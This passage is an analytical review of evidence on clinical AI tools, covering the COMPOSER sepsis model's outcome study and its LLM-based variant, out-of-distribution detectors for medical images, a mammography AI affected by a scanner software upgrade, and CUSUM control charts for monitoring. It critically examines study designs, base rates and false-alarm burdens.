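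Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 adults who had sepsis in the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. Hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. The widely quoted 17% reduction is larger because it compares the 9.5% with the mortality expected without COMPOSER, which was estimated with a statistical model at 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 fewer deaths.

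More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a rise in mortality that the statistical model predicted but did not happen. The prediction was reasonable because the five months included the winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse, and the model also adjusted for age, severity, other illnesses, COVID-19 and how busy the departments were. But the estimated benefit depends on that adjustment being right. The unadjusted difference of 0.8 points is well within what chance could produce with this many patients.

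Care did improve in ways that could save lives. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, whereas the statistical model had predicted almost no change. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor, though nurses may have made that promise for the patients who looked sickest.

The study was not randomized and had no comparison hospital over the same months. Staff also had months of preparation and training, which could by themselves have made them more alert to sepsis. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at the safety-net hospital but not at the other site. Boussina and colleagues did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

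The definition of sepsis could also have affected the result. A patient counted as septic only if doctors had taken blood cultures and given at least four days of antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to treat more patients who were only mildly ill, those patients would have joined the septic group and lowered its mortality even if the alerts saved no one. The departments recorded about 7.9 septic patients a day after the launch, up from 7.2. This bias is possible but unproven, because winter could explain the increase and the patients were about as ill as before on the usual measures.

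The study tested the alert together with the training and the nurses' response, and it had no group that used COMPOSER without the rejection test. So even if the whole benefit is real, the study can't show whether declining to predict helped anyone.

Results from other hospitals would be stronger evidence. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, Gabriel Wardi, one of the researchers, calls testing the tool at other sites "a big goal". *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a later multicentre study, used COMPOSER's scores to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis, but did not test what happens when a hospital turns on the alerts. The company Clairyon now markets COMPOSER, and in June 2026 *A Race Against Time*, an announcement by its partner SEQSTER, still relied on the 17% figure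 from San Diego. Clairyon (2026) also announced a randomized trial, but it tested software that reviews charts to measure the quality of sepsis care.

HealthITAnalytics reports that the San Diego health system has also deployed the model in inpatient units, whereas Wardi described this as the next step. According to the 2021 paper, the algorithm was not optimized for wards outside intensive care, where staff take measurements less often. Unless the developers have since adapted and tested it for those wards, using it there would be out of scope, even for patients who pass the familiarity test.

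### A language model for borderline scores

A newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, uses a large language model as a second check for patients with scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). Above 0.75, the system raises an alert without this check.

The language model searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculator then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, with a sensitivity of 34%.

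These borderline patients differ from those COMPOSER labels indeterminate. A borderline patient may look like many patients in the training data, some with sepsis and some without, whereas an indeterminate patient doesn't look enough like either group. The familiarity test still rejects indeterminate patients, so the new version leaves open what to do with them.

The researchers ran the system on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024 without showing staff the alerts. Adding the language model raised the PPV from 25.1% to 58.2% and left sensitivity unchanged at 70.8%. All these patients had scored above 0.5 at least once, so the sensitivity figure excludes any septic patient whose score never got that high.

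The PPV is also probably too favourable. The researchers counted an alert as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions for a septic patient, but counted a false alarm only if it came first for a non-septic patient. A non-septic patient with severe sepsis in third place could therefore set off an alert on the ward that the study would not count as a false alarm. Two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so many of those alerts could still have been useful.

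### Indeterminate and low risk on the ward

In their 2021 paper, Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. Their data allow a rough estimate of how much the two differ in risk. If 3% of 10,000 patient-hours in intensive care are septic, and COMPOSER labels 13% of the septic hours and 26% of the others indeterminate, the indeterminate group will contain 39 septic hours and about 2,520 non-septic ones. About 1.5% of the indeterminate hours are then septic. At Emory, 0.9% of hours with a low score and 24.3% of hours with an alert were septic.

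On average, then, an indeterminate patient is only slightly more likely to be septic than a low-risk one. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, about five patients would be indeterminate at any given time, too many for a doctor to reassess every hour. Treating every indeterminate result as an alarm would undo the reduction in false alarms.

But a low score means that the model has assessed the patient and found little sign of sepsis, whereas "indeterminate" means that there is no assessment to rely on. The researchers worry that a patient with few measurements could get a low score just because data are missing, which would falsely reassure staff. The indeterminate label prevents this, provided staff can see it.

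It isn't clear that staff in San Diego could tell an indeterminate result from a low score. Boussina and colleagues describe an alert for high scores but mention no message for indeterminate ones. If there was no such message, a nurse would have seen nothing in either case and could easily have assumed the patient was fine. The safest rule for such a system is that staff never treat the absence of an alert as evidence against sepsis and keep up their usual checks. The researchers similarly suggest running the software alongside standard care as a second check.

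They also propose grouping indeterminate patients by the action they need. If the main problem is missing data, the software could suggest laboratory tests to fill the gap. This seems to be their most useful idea, because the nurse gets a specific task and the model may be able to give a score an hour later. If the record is complete but unusual, more tests may not help, and a doctor would have to judge the patient without the model.

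The researchers would also separate indeterminate patients with high underlying scores from those with low ones. This could help staff decide whom to see first, but it brings back the score that the test was supposed to withhold. A hospital would first need to find out how accurate these patients' scores are, which it could do by storing the scores without showing them to staff and later comparing them with the patients' outcomes.

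### Rejections as a trigger for review

Shashikumar and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate results each week or month. A rise could trigger a review under a plan agreed in advance, and the review might lead to retraining the model on local patients. The great advantage of this measure is that a hospital can count indeterminate results the same day, whereas it can calculate sensitivity or PPV only after establishing who had sepsis.

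A rise would still need investigating, because it can have harmless causes. Suppose a hospital's rate is 25% in intensive care and 14% in the emergency department. If intensive care grows from 30% to 60% of the monitored hours, the combined rate rises from about 17% to 21%, even though neither unit's rate has changed. Tracking each unit separately avoids this.

A steady rejection rate is harder to interpret because performance can still worsen, as it did in the 2021 results. In intensive care, the model rejected between 24.6% and 27.8% of non-septic windows in all three cohorts, two from San Diego and one from Emory. But the share of accepted non-septic windows with a false positive was 7.0% in the San Diego test group and 9.3% at Emory. The PPV fell from 38.0% to 24.3%, partly because sepsis was less common at Emory. A hospital that watched only the rejection rate might have concluded that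 the model performed almost as well at Emory as in San Diego.

The pandemic would have been a natural test of this approach, but the 2021 evaluation used no data from after February 2020. When COMPOSER went into use in San Diego, staff monitored the median of each input against fixed limits and checked sensitivity and PPV every two weeks. Performance had not fallen far enough to require retraining by the time Boussina and colleagues published their results. Their article does not give the indeterminate rate over those months, so it is unknown whether staff could have detected a problem earlier from that rate than from their existing checks.

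## Detecting single images that a model was not built for

COMPOSER's familiarity test works on 40 items from a patient's record, but an X-ray contains millions of pixels and can be unusual in ways nobody thought to record, such as a pacemaker, or a disease absent from the training data. Researchers have tested dozens of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on medical images, and the results depend heavily on what makes an image unusual.

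### Checks that need no detector

Hospitals usually store scans as DICOM files, a standard format that keeps facts about the patient and the machine alongside the image. Before the model runs, a program can read the body part, the patient's age and the scanner's make and model, and compare them with the model's operating conditions. This check takes almost no computation and catches images that look normal, such as the children's chest X-rays on which adult-trained models gave false alarms.

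Some of these fields may be blank or wrong, so the picture is worth checking too. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical AI company VUNO, tests software that only checks whether an image is an ordinary colour photograph of the retina. The study used 61,143 images, including brain scans, chest X-rays, images of teeth and skin, and other kinds of retinal image. It compared a deep neural network with a much simpler model that used 39 measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark.

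Both models separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the simple model took 31 milliseconds per image and the deep model took 183. Two of the four image sources in the external test were also training sources, so the test was not fully independent, though this may not have mattered much because the task is so easy.

Neither kind of check will catch everything. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pen mark on a patient's skin won't show up in the metadata. An image of an unfamiliar eye disease would also pass a retina check, because it still shows a retina. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant for these cases.

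### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the detector flags the image if the highest probability is low. An X-ray with 97% for pneumonia and 3% for no pneumonia would pass, while one with 55% and 45% might not. This method is limited because the probabilities must always add up to 1, so a model with only those two answers has to divide 100% between them even if the X-ray shows a knee. A variant that needs more computation runs several versions of the model and measures how much they disagree.

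Another family measures distance. As an image passes through a neural network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, the model's internal representation. The detector stores the representations of the training images and calculates how far the new one is from them. COMPOSER's conformal test also starts from a comparison of this kind. For images, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, D:

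D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's representation, μ is the average of the training images' representations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose a representation had only two numbers, which varied independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image 5 above average on only the first number would have a distance of 5/1 = 5. An image 5 above average on only the second would have a distance of 5/10 = 0.5, because training images often differ from the average by that much on the second number.

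The Mahalanobis distance treats the training images as one cloud around an average (or one cloud per diagnosis). If they actually form two clusters, say from two makes of scanner, a strange image halfway between the clusters could look typical. The nearest-neighbour version avoids this by measuring the distance to the k-th closest training image:

d = ‖f(x) − f(zₖ)‖

In this formula, x is the image, f converts an image into its representation, and zₖ is the k-th closest training image. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on models that outline the liver in scans. For one model, preparing the Mahalanobis calculation on the full representation took about 2.6 hours, and the result was no better than chance. The Mahalanobis distance became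 fast and useful only after they compressed the representation to 256 numbers. The nearest-neighbour distance worked without compression and took about 0.02 seconds per MRI scan.

The third family of methods compares the new image with the training images themselves. Developers usually can't send those images to every hospital, because the collections are huge and often private or proprietary. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison without moving either side's images. It trains a small network to tell the new image apart from the training images and measures how long this takes, which should be less time for an unusual image.

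The developer and the hospital start with identical copies of the network. The developer trains its copy on the training images, labeled "not the new scan", and the hospital trains its copy on the new scan alone, with the opposite label. They average the two copies, with 80% of the weight on the developer's, and start another round from the result. They stop when the combined network reliably recognizes the new scan and rejects at least 85% of the training images. The fewer rounds this takes, the more unusual the scan. Random cropping and flipping stop the network from memorizing the one scan, which it could do just as quickly for an ordinary image.

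In the better-performing version, the developer uses only training images with the same diagnosis that the main model gave the new scan. Each check takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes, so checking 10,000 images one after another would take between 111 and 667 hours.

### OpenMIBOOD's graded tests

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such detectors on medical images. It tests 24 methods that developers can add to a finished model, all of which belong to the confidence family, the distance family or a combination of the two. Its 14 datasets are divided into three groups. Each group is built around one model and contains images that differ increasingly from that model's training data.

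| | Tissue slides | Gallbladder surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Recognize dividing cells | Identify the surgical instrument | Distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on MRI |
| Same task, changed appearance | Different slide scanners | Smoke in the picture | A different MRI scanner or type of MRI |
| Near | Other cancers, some from dogs | Other instruments and operations, including robotic surgery on pigs | Strokes, brain tumours, CT instead of MRI |
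| Far | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery | Heart and abdomen |

The AUROC here measures how well a method separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, rather than ill patients from healthy ones. The results are for the "near" images, which the researchers consider the most dangerous.

| Method | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
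| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ViM (distance plus confidence) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Highest probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The model's own confidence was almost useless for detecting unfamiliar images. In the surgery test, the model gave an average probability of 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it applied the same label to images from robotic surgery on pigs. It seems to have used "grasper" for instruments that fitted none of its other categories.

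Gutbrod and colleagues call the results of the top-scoring method, which reached 0.96, potentially misleading. The method combines distances from many layers and learns how much weight to give each one from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The researchers also tuned the other methods on a separate portion of the unfamiliar "near" datasets. A hospital can't do this for a disease or scanner it has not yet encountered.

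The method also mostly detected changes in how the images looked. It was nearly perfect on slides that differed in species, cell type, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse on slides that differed from the training data only in cell type. The good results on brain scans may also reflect how the images looked, because the stroke and tumour scans came from other collections and the detectors could have responded to how those scans were made instead of to the disease.

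On ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, methods based on the model's probabilities or raw scores tended to do better, whereas distance methods did better on the medical images. ViM, which combines the two approaches, came closest to working on both, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the medical tests and 0.72 on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and medical models have fewer categories, so familiar images form tighter clusters, but they leave this explanation for future research to test. A developer should not choose a detector for X-rays based on how well it ranks on ordinary photographs.

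### Why the retina check is easy and a new disease is hard

A chest X-ray differs from a retinal photograph in shape, colour, background and texture, so almost any measurement will separate them. Developers also know roughly which wrong images turn up in a clinic, so they can collect examples and train a classifier on them, as the VUNO team did.

An unfamiliar disease may change only a small part of an otherwise ordinary image. Differences in size, age and position among healthy patients can alter the image more than the disease does. There are also no example images of a disease that has not appeared yet.

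A new scanner is difficult to detect for a different reason. Training teaches a model to ignore features that do not help with its task, often including those that distinguish one make of scanner from another. On tissue slides from other scanners, the Mahalanobis distance computed from a late layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, while the many-layer version, which also uses the early layers, reached 0.99. Early layers respond to basic features such as edges and colours, where a change of scanner is easier to see. On the brain scans, even the late layer gave 0.96, so late layers do not always miss a new scanner. A metadata check would usually identify a new scanner without either method.

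Detection methods can miss even images from a completely different part of the body. When a gallbladder surgery model received pictures of bowel polyps and cataract operations, the late-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 0.51 at detecting them, about the same as guessing. The model was often very confident that the bowel pictures contained no instrument, and for many of them this may well have been correct, even though the model was not built for such pictures.

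### Ink marks and the invisible gorilla

Detectors often do better at spotting a foreign object when it resembles the part of the image that the model uses for its task. Anthony and colleagues named this finding after a well-known psychology experiment in which people counted how often players in white shirts passed a basketball, and many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

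In one study, researchers trained models to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using only pictures without ink, rulers or colour charts, and then tested whether detectors could flag pictures with ink marks. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is close in colour to the lesions, than for black ink. None of the 40 detectors in the study scored above 0.75 for ink in colours unlike a lesion (green, purple or black), even with the best settings for each method.

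The pictures with black ink might have differed from those with red ink in some other way. To rule this out, the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts in some of the skin photographs, and most detectors again did worse on charts that did not resemble a lesion. They also tested a Mahalanobis detector for a model of heart enlargement on chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright. The detector was better at finding small bright squares than small dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the model, the detector became better at finding dark squares.

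This is partly because the Mahalanobis distance, as in the two-number example above, gives little weight to features that vary a lot among the training images. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in the colour of the marks tended to show up in those features, so the distance partly discounted them. Methods that use hidden layers lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the marks did not resemble a lesion, compared with 1.5 points for confidence-based methods. Many of the confidence-based methods had low accuracy to begin with, so their smaller loss does not make them the better choice.

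Removing the most colour-sensitive features from the calculation narrowed the gap. The researchers identified these features using colour charts, but the correction also helped with ink, so it may work for other marks too. Training the model on randomly recoloured images was less reliable, and the strongest version lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.5 percentage points.

Purple ink reduced the skin model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, so a clinic would want to detect both. A developer who tested a detector only on red ink would greatly overestimate its performance.

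### What 590 flags contain

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unsuitable images are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are unsuitable, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 95 images and wrongly flags 495, so only 16% of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of suitable images.

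The 5% is also optimistic. Wagner and colleagues report the share of familiar images that each method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Their own method had a rate of 5% only when the unfamiliar images were cell images from completely different medical applications. The numbers below apply its rates on harder tasks to the same 10,000 images.

| What makes the image unusual | Familiar images wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Right flags | Share of flags that are right |
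|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5% | 495 | 95 | 16% |
| Ruler in a skin photograph | 40% | 3,974 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Pacemaker in a chest X-ray | 61% | 5,991 | 95 | 1.6% |
| Text on a breast ultrasound | 68% | 6,718 | 95 | 1.4% |

Picking images at random would give a share of 1%. These results were still better than those of the seven rival methods on the same three tasks. Using the model's highest probability would have meant flagging every image.

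A hospital could raise the threshold and accept missing more of the unusual images. It could also send only the highest-scoring images to a radiologist, or use the flags only to prompt a quick look by the technician who took the picture. The technician could spot a ruler in a second, so checking a false alarm would take little time. If every flag led to a second full reading, the 590 flags in the example might already be too many.

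Metadata checks reduce the number of unsuitable images that get through, but they also make the detector's flags less reliable. If such a check first removes 80 of the 100 out-of-scope images, and the detector still catches 95% of the remaining 20, it will raise 19 correct flags and the same 495 false ones. The whole system is safer, because it catches 99 of the 100 images instead of 95, but fewer than 4% of the detector's flags are correct, so staff who respond to them will rarely find an unsuitable image.

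### Unusual is not the same as wrongly read

All these figures measure whether a detector recognizes an unfamiliar image, but a clinician would rather know whether the model's result is wrong. For example, a chest X-ray showing a pacemaker is unfamiliar to a model trained without such images, but the model may still measure the heart correctly.

Woodland and colleagues tested this more directly. They counted a scan as OOD if the model had outlined the liver poorly, whatever the scan looked like. They compared the model's outline with a reference outline using the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. They counted a score below 0.95 as poor, but lowered the threshold to 0.80 for one model that almost never reached 0.95.

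| Model | Test scans | Poor outlines | AUROC of best distance method | AUROC of highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MRI model | 27 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Later MRI model, scans from another hospital | 352 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| CT model | 248 | 22 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The scores predicted errors very well in the smallest test but only moderately in the CT test, and neither approach was consistently better. The researchers chose the settings for each distance method that worked best on these same scans, so a hospital should expect somewhat weaker results. For a fourth model, the best AUROC was 0.98, but that figure depends on only three good outlines, because the other 349 of the 352 counted as poor.

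The later MRI model shows the base-rate problem with real scans. A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance that caught at least 90% of the seven poor outlines would also have flagged 34% of the 345 acceptable ones, or about 117 scans.

In the smallest test, six images got noticeably high distance scores. All came from one patient, who had a large liver tumour and was missing parts of the liver. The quality of the six outlines varied widely, so the scores could identify the patient as unusual without showing which outlines needed correcting.

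Anthony and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.39 between how well the Mahalanobis method detected each ink colour and how much that colour reduced the skin model's accuracy, though they compared just a handful of colours. This result fits the earlier experiment with brightened photographs.

Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), compared existing detectors on tables of data from patient records. The detectors found obvious cases but did poorly on subtle shifts, much like the methods in *Trust Issues*.

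The thesis also examined predictions for intensive care patients and predictions of falls, and in both cases the models performed worse for OOD patients. This is good evidence that detectors can identify groups for whom a model is less reliable, which matters when a health system uses predicted outcomes to compare intensive care units. A unit with many OOD patients could look better or worse than it is because the predictions for them are poor. But a higher error rate in a group does not mean that the model is wrong about any particular patient in it.

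Before acting on flags, a hospital could run the detector on past images with known diagnoses and compare the model's error rates on flagged and unflagged images. If the model is wrong for 6% of flagged images and 5% of the others, reviewing flagged images is hardly worth the time. If the figures are 30% and 5%, a second reading of flagged images makes sense even though the model is right about most of them.

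### A similarity check before each use

The Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, wants doctors to have an automatic check of this kind for every patient. In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Coleman (2026) proposes a voluntary system, Digital Similarity Analysis, for devices that read medical images. Before the device runs, separate software would compare the patient's image with the images the manufacturer used to train and test the device. If the image was an outlier, the doctor could skip the device, have its result checked, or use the result with less confidence.

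Coleman mainly argues that doctors can learn little about one patient from descriptions of whole groups. A manufacturer may have included many women in their seventies in its training data and still have few images that resemble a particular woman's scan. Doctors may also not read such descriptions, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep them vague. The proposed check would compare a patient's scan with the training images on the manufacturer's computers or in a private cloud, so the manufacturer would never have to publish its images. Hospitals would buy the check as standard software, which should cost less than hiring consultants to certify each device and so help small rural hospitals.

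The software would combine four measurements: the image's similarity to the training set as a whole, the number of training images that closely resemble it, its similarity to the test set as a whole, and its similarity to the closest single test image. The two test-set measurements would count for more, because the manufacturer has measured the device's performance on the test images.

The DIsoN experiments support part of this case by showing that a hospital can compare a scan with private training images, and that doing so can work better than using stored summaries. Averaged over tests with rulers, pacemakers and text on ultrasound images, DIsoN had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best other method. It also protects the patient's privacy better than the Paragon proposal would, because the hospital sends only the network's updated parameters, while the Paragon proposal would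 have it upload the image itself.

But DIsoN starts from the diagnostic model's own network, while Digital Similarity Analysis would compare more general visual features so that manufacturers do not have to reveal how their devices work. Judging by the OpenMIBOOD results, Digital Similarity Analysis would probably be good at detecting differences in equipment, which Coleman expects to be one of its strengths, and poor at detecting an unfamiliar disease in an otherwise ordinary image. Even DIsoN had an AUROC of only 0.61 on the slides that differed from the training data in cell type but came from the same scanner and laboratory. An image of an unusual disease could pass the check, and the doctor might then trust the device more than before.

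The other difficulty is false alarms. A doctor who gets warnings about half of all patients will soon ignore them, and the proposal does not estimate how many warnings there would be. Coleman acknowledges that an image being an outlier does not predict that the model will fail on it, and that researchers still have to find suitable thresholds through testing. The advice to use the result with less confidence is therefore hard to follow, because nobody can tell the doctor how much to lower that confidence.

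Coleman criticizes certification partly because it requires large collections of real patient images with expert diagnoses, a requirement the proposal is supposed to avoid. But finding a threshold above which the device makes more mistakes would require the same kind of collection, probably for each type of device. Manufacturers could reuse their test images, but these may contain few of the outliers that matter.

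The check would not replace disclosure by the manufacturer either. A hospital needs to know before it buys a device whether the manufacturer tested it on children or on the hospital's make of scanner, but staff see the similarity score only when a patient is waiting. They also can't tell from the score whether the problem is the patient's anatomy, the scanner or a pen mark, each of which calls for a different response.

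The proposal is still worth a trial because it is voluntary and the experiments suggest that comparison with training images can help. A manufacturer could start with stored scans from several hospitals and report how many scans per 1,000 it flags and how often the device is wrong on flagged and unflagged scans.

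## Detecting change over time: a mammography software upgrade

Between April 2016 and March 2019, the NHS in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, screened women aged about 50 to 70 for breast cancer on five X-ray machines of the same make and model. Two people read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and a third settled disagreements. The readers recalled 5.0% of the women for further tests. For a later study by researchers in Aberdeen, Kheiron Medical Technologies ran its commercial AI, Mia, on the stored images from 55,916 of these visits. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold. The company ran Mia without access to the clinical outcomes, and the researchers then compared the scores with those outcomes.

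At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women. Mia was good at ranking women with cancer above women without it (AUROC 0.95), but its scores were too high for that threshold. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including an older model from the same maker, but had never evaluated it on this model.

The researchers gave the company some of the Scottish data, and it set a new threshold of 0.2938. They plotted the monthly recall rates at this threshold and found that the rates jumped suddenly on four machines, on different dates. Mia had not changed, but the image file headers showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old software throughout.

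| Monthly recall rate | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The human reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, which helps to explain the jump. If more women had arrived with suspicious changes in their breasts, the reader would probably have recalled more of them too. The upgrade had changed the images in a way that affected Mia but not people, so a radiologist looking at one mammogram would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Even a detector that checked single images might have found each one acceptable. The change was obvious only in the results for hundreds of women.

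### The effect of new thresholds

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 visits that the company had not used to set them.

| | Original threshold | Threshold for each version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
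| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
| Other women recalled | 21,631 | 5,619 | 2,185 |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 unnecessary recalls, but Mia flagged 21 fewer cancers. Its recall rate was still above the UK's limit of 9%. The researchers concluded that Mia would work best alongside human readers, as the company recommends. The comparison slightly favours the human reader, because routine screening had found all 303 cancers. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds.

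The main results give one AUROC for both software versions together, so they don't show whether the upgrade also made Mia worse at ranking women, a problem that a new threshold could not fix.

Google's mammography AI had a similar problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services, followed by a trial run on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, in which the AI did not affect anyone's care. The data in the trial run had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. Many studies could not have revealed this problem because, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, most evaluate one algorithm at one site, on one machine from one vendor.

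### What to watch when the diagnosis comes late

A hospital can monitor what goes into a model, what comes out, or how often the model is right.

| | Inputs | Outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital needs | Images, or the facts in their headers | The model's scores or recommendations | Confirmed diagnoses |
| Earliest reaction in breast screening | The same day | The same day | Weeks for women who have a biopsy, up to three years for missed cancers |
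| Clue in Grampian | A new software version in the header | A recall rate about three times as high | Many more recalls of healthy women |
| What it can miss | A change in what the same image means | Changes that leave the scores alone, and opposite changes that cancel out | Small changes, and changes in small groups of patients |

Accuracy matters most to patients, but measuring it takes a long time when the disease is rare. Screening in Grampian found about eight cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose a programme wants to know whether its AI's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 70 women with cancer, which means screening about 8,600 women. That would have taken Grampian five or six months, and it would take a centre that screens 5,000 women a year about 21 months.

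The share of women the AI recalls can reveal a change much sooner. If the AI normally recalls 11% of women, it will seldom recall more than 20 in a group of 100 by chance. After the upgrade, it would have recalled about 30.

The best measures to monitor depend partly on the disease. Doctors usually know within days whether a hospital patient has sepsis, so the team running COMPOSER in San Diego could check its sensitivity and PPV every two weeks as well as tracking its inputs. A breast-screening programme can't confirm its results that quickly, so it has to rely on inputs and outputs for early warning.

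### Adding up small changes

Control charts were developed for factories, to separate ordinary variation from variation with a specific cause that someone should find. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends them for clinical AI. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the usual average. This works for large jumps, but a small, lasting rise may never push a single reading past that limit.

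A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive readings:

S = max(0, previous S + x − μ − k)

Here x is the new reading, such as today's recall rate, and μ is its usual average. The allowance k is the amount by which a reading may exceed the average before it counts as evidence of a rise. S starts at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Because S can't fall below 0, a long run of low readings can't push it so far down that a later rise goes unnoticed. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

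With k = 0.5 and h = 4, both in standard deviations, if every reading is exactly 1 standard deviation above average, each adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to S. After eight readings, S is 4, which equals the limit but does not exceed it. The ninth reading takes S to 4.5 and raises the alarm.

The Scottish upgrade would have taken less time to detect. Suppose one machine screens 15 women a day and the AI normally recalls 11% of them, or 1.65 a day, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. After the upgrade, it recalls 30%, or 4.5 a day. That is about 2.35 standard deviations above the old average, so each day adds about 1.85 to S, and the alarm comes on the third day. If the programme kept one chart for five such machines and upgraded only one machine, the alarm would come on the eighth day, because the other four would dilute the change. A separate chart for each machine is therefore better.

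Real readings vary, so a chart will sometimes signal early, late or when nothing has changed. The next table gives long-run averages for charts that detect only a rise, assuming independent, normally distributed readings.

| Rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to notice a rise of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | About 340 | 8 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | About 930 | 10 |
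| One reading more than 3 standard deviations above average | About 740 | 44 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times less frequent but delays a true alarm by two readings. At the lower limit, a single daily chart gives a false alarm every 340 days, which is easy to tolerate. A hospital with 20 independent charts would have one about every 17 days, so it may prefer the higher limit. False alarms might also be more frequent than the table shows, because hospital data are seldom independent from day to day. If a clinic sees older women on Mondays, for example, the chart needs to allow for that.

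### Experiments with simulated and real changes

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, at the FDA's laboratory and two universities, tested control charts on streams of medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They scored how similar each image was to the average training image and averaged these scores over each simulated day of 100 images. During the first 30 days, at most 1% of the images were of the wrong kind. The researchers then increased that share.

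| Unsuitable images | Share from day 31 | First CUSUM alarm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| CT slices from the wrong angle | 3–5% | After two days |
| Other scans among chest X-rays | 2–4% | The same day |
| Children's X-rays among adults' | 3–5% | Within a day, but with false alarms before the change |

The three-standard-deviation rule was good at catching single images but did worse on daily averages, which a few strange images barely change. For the CT slices, its first alarm came on day 34.

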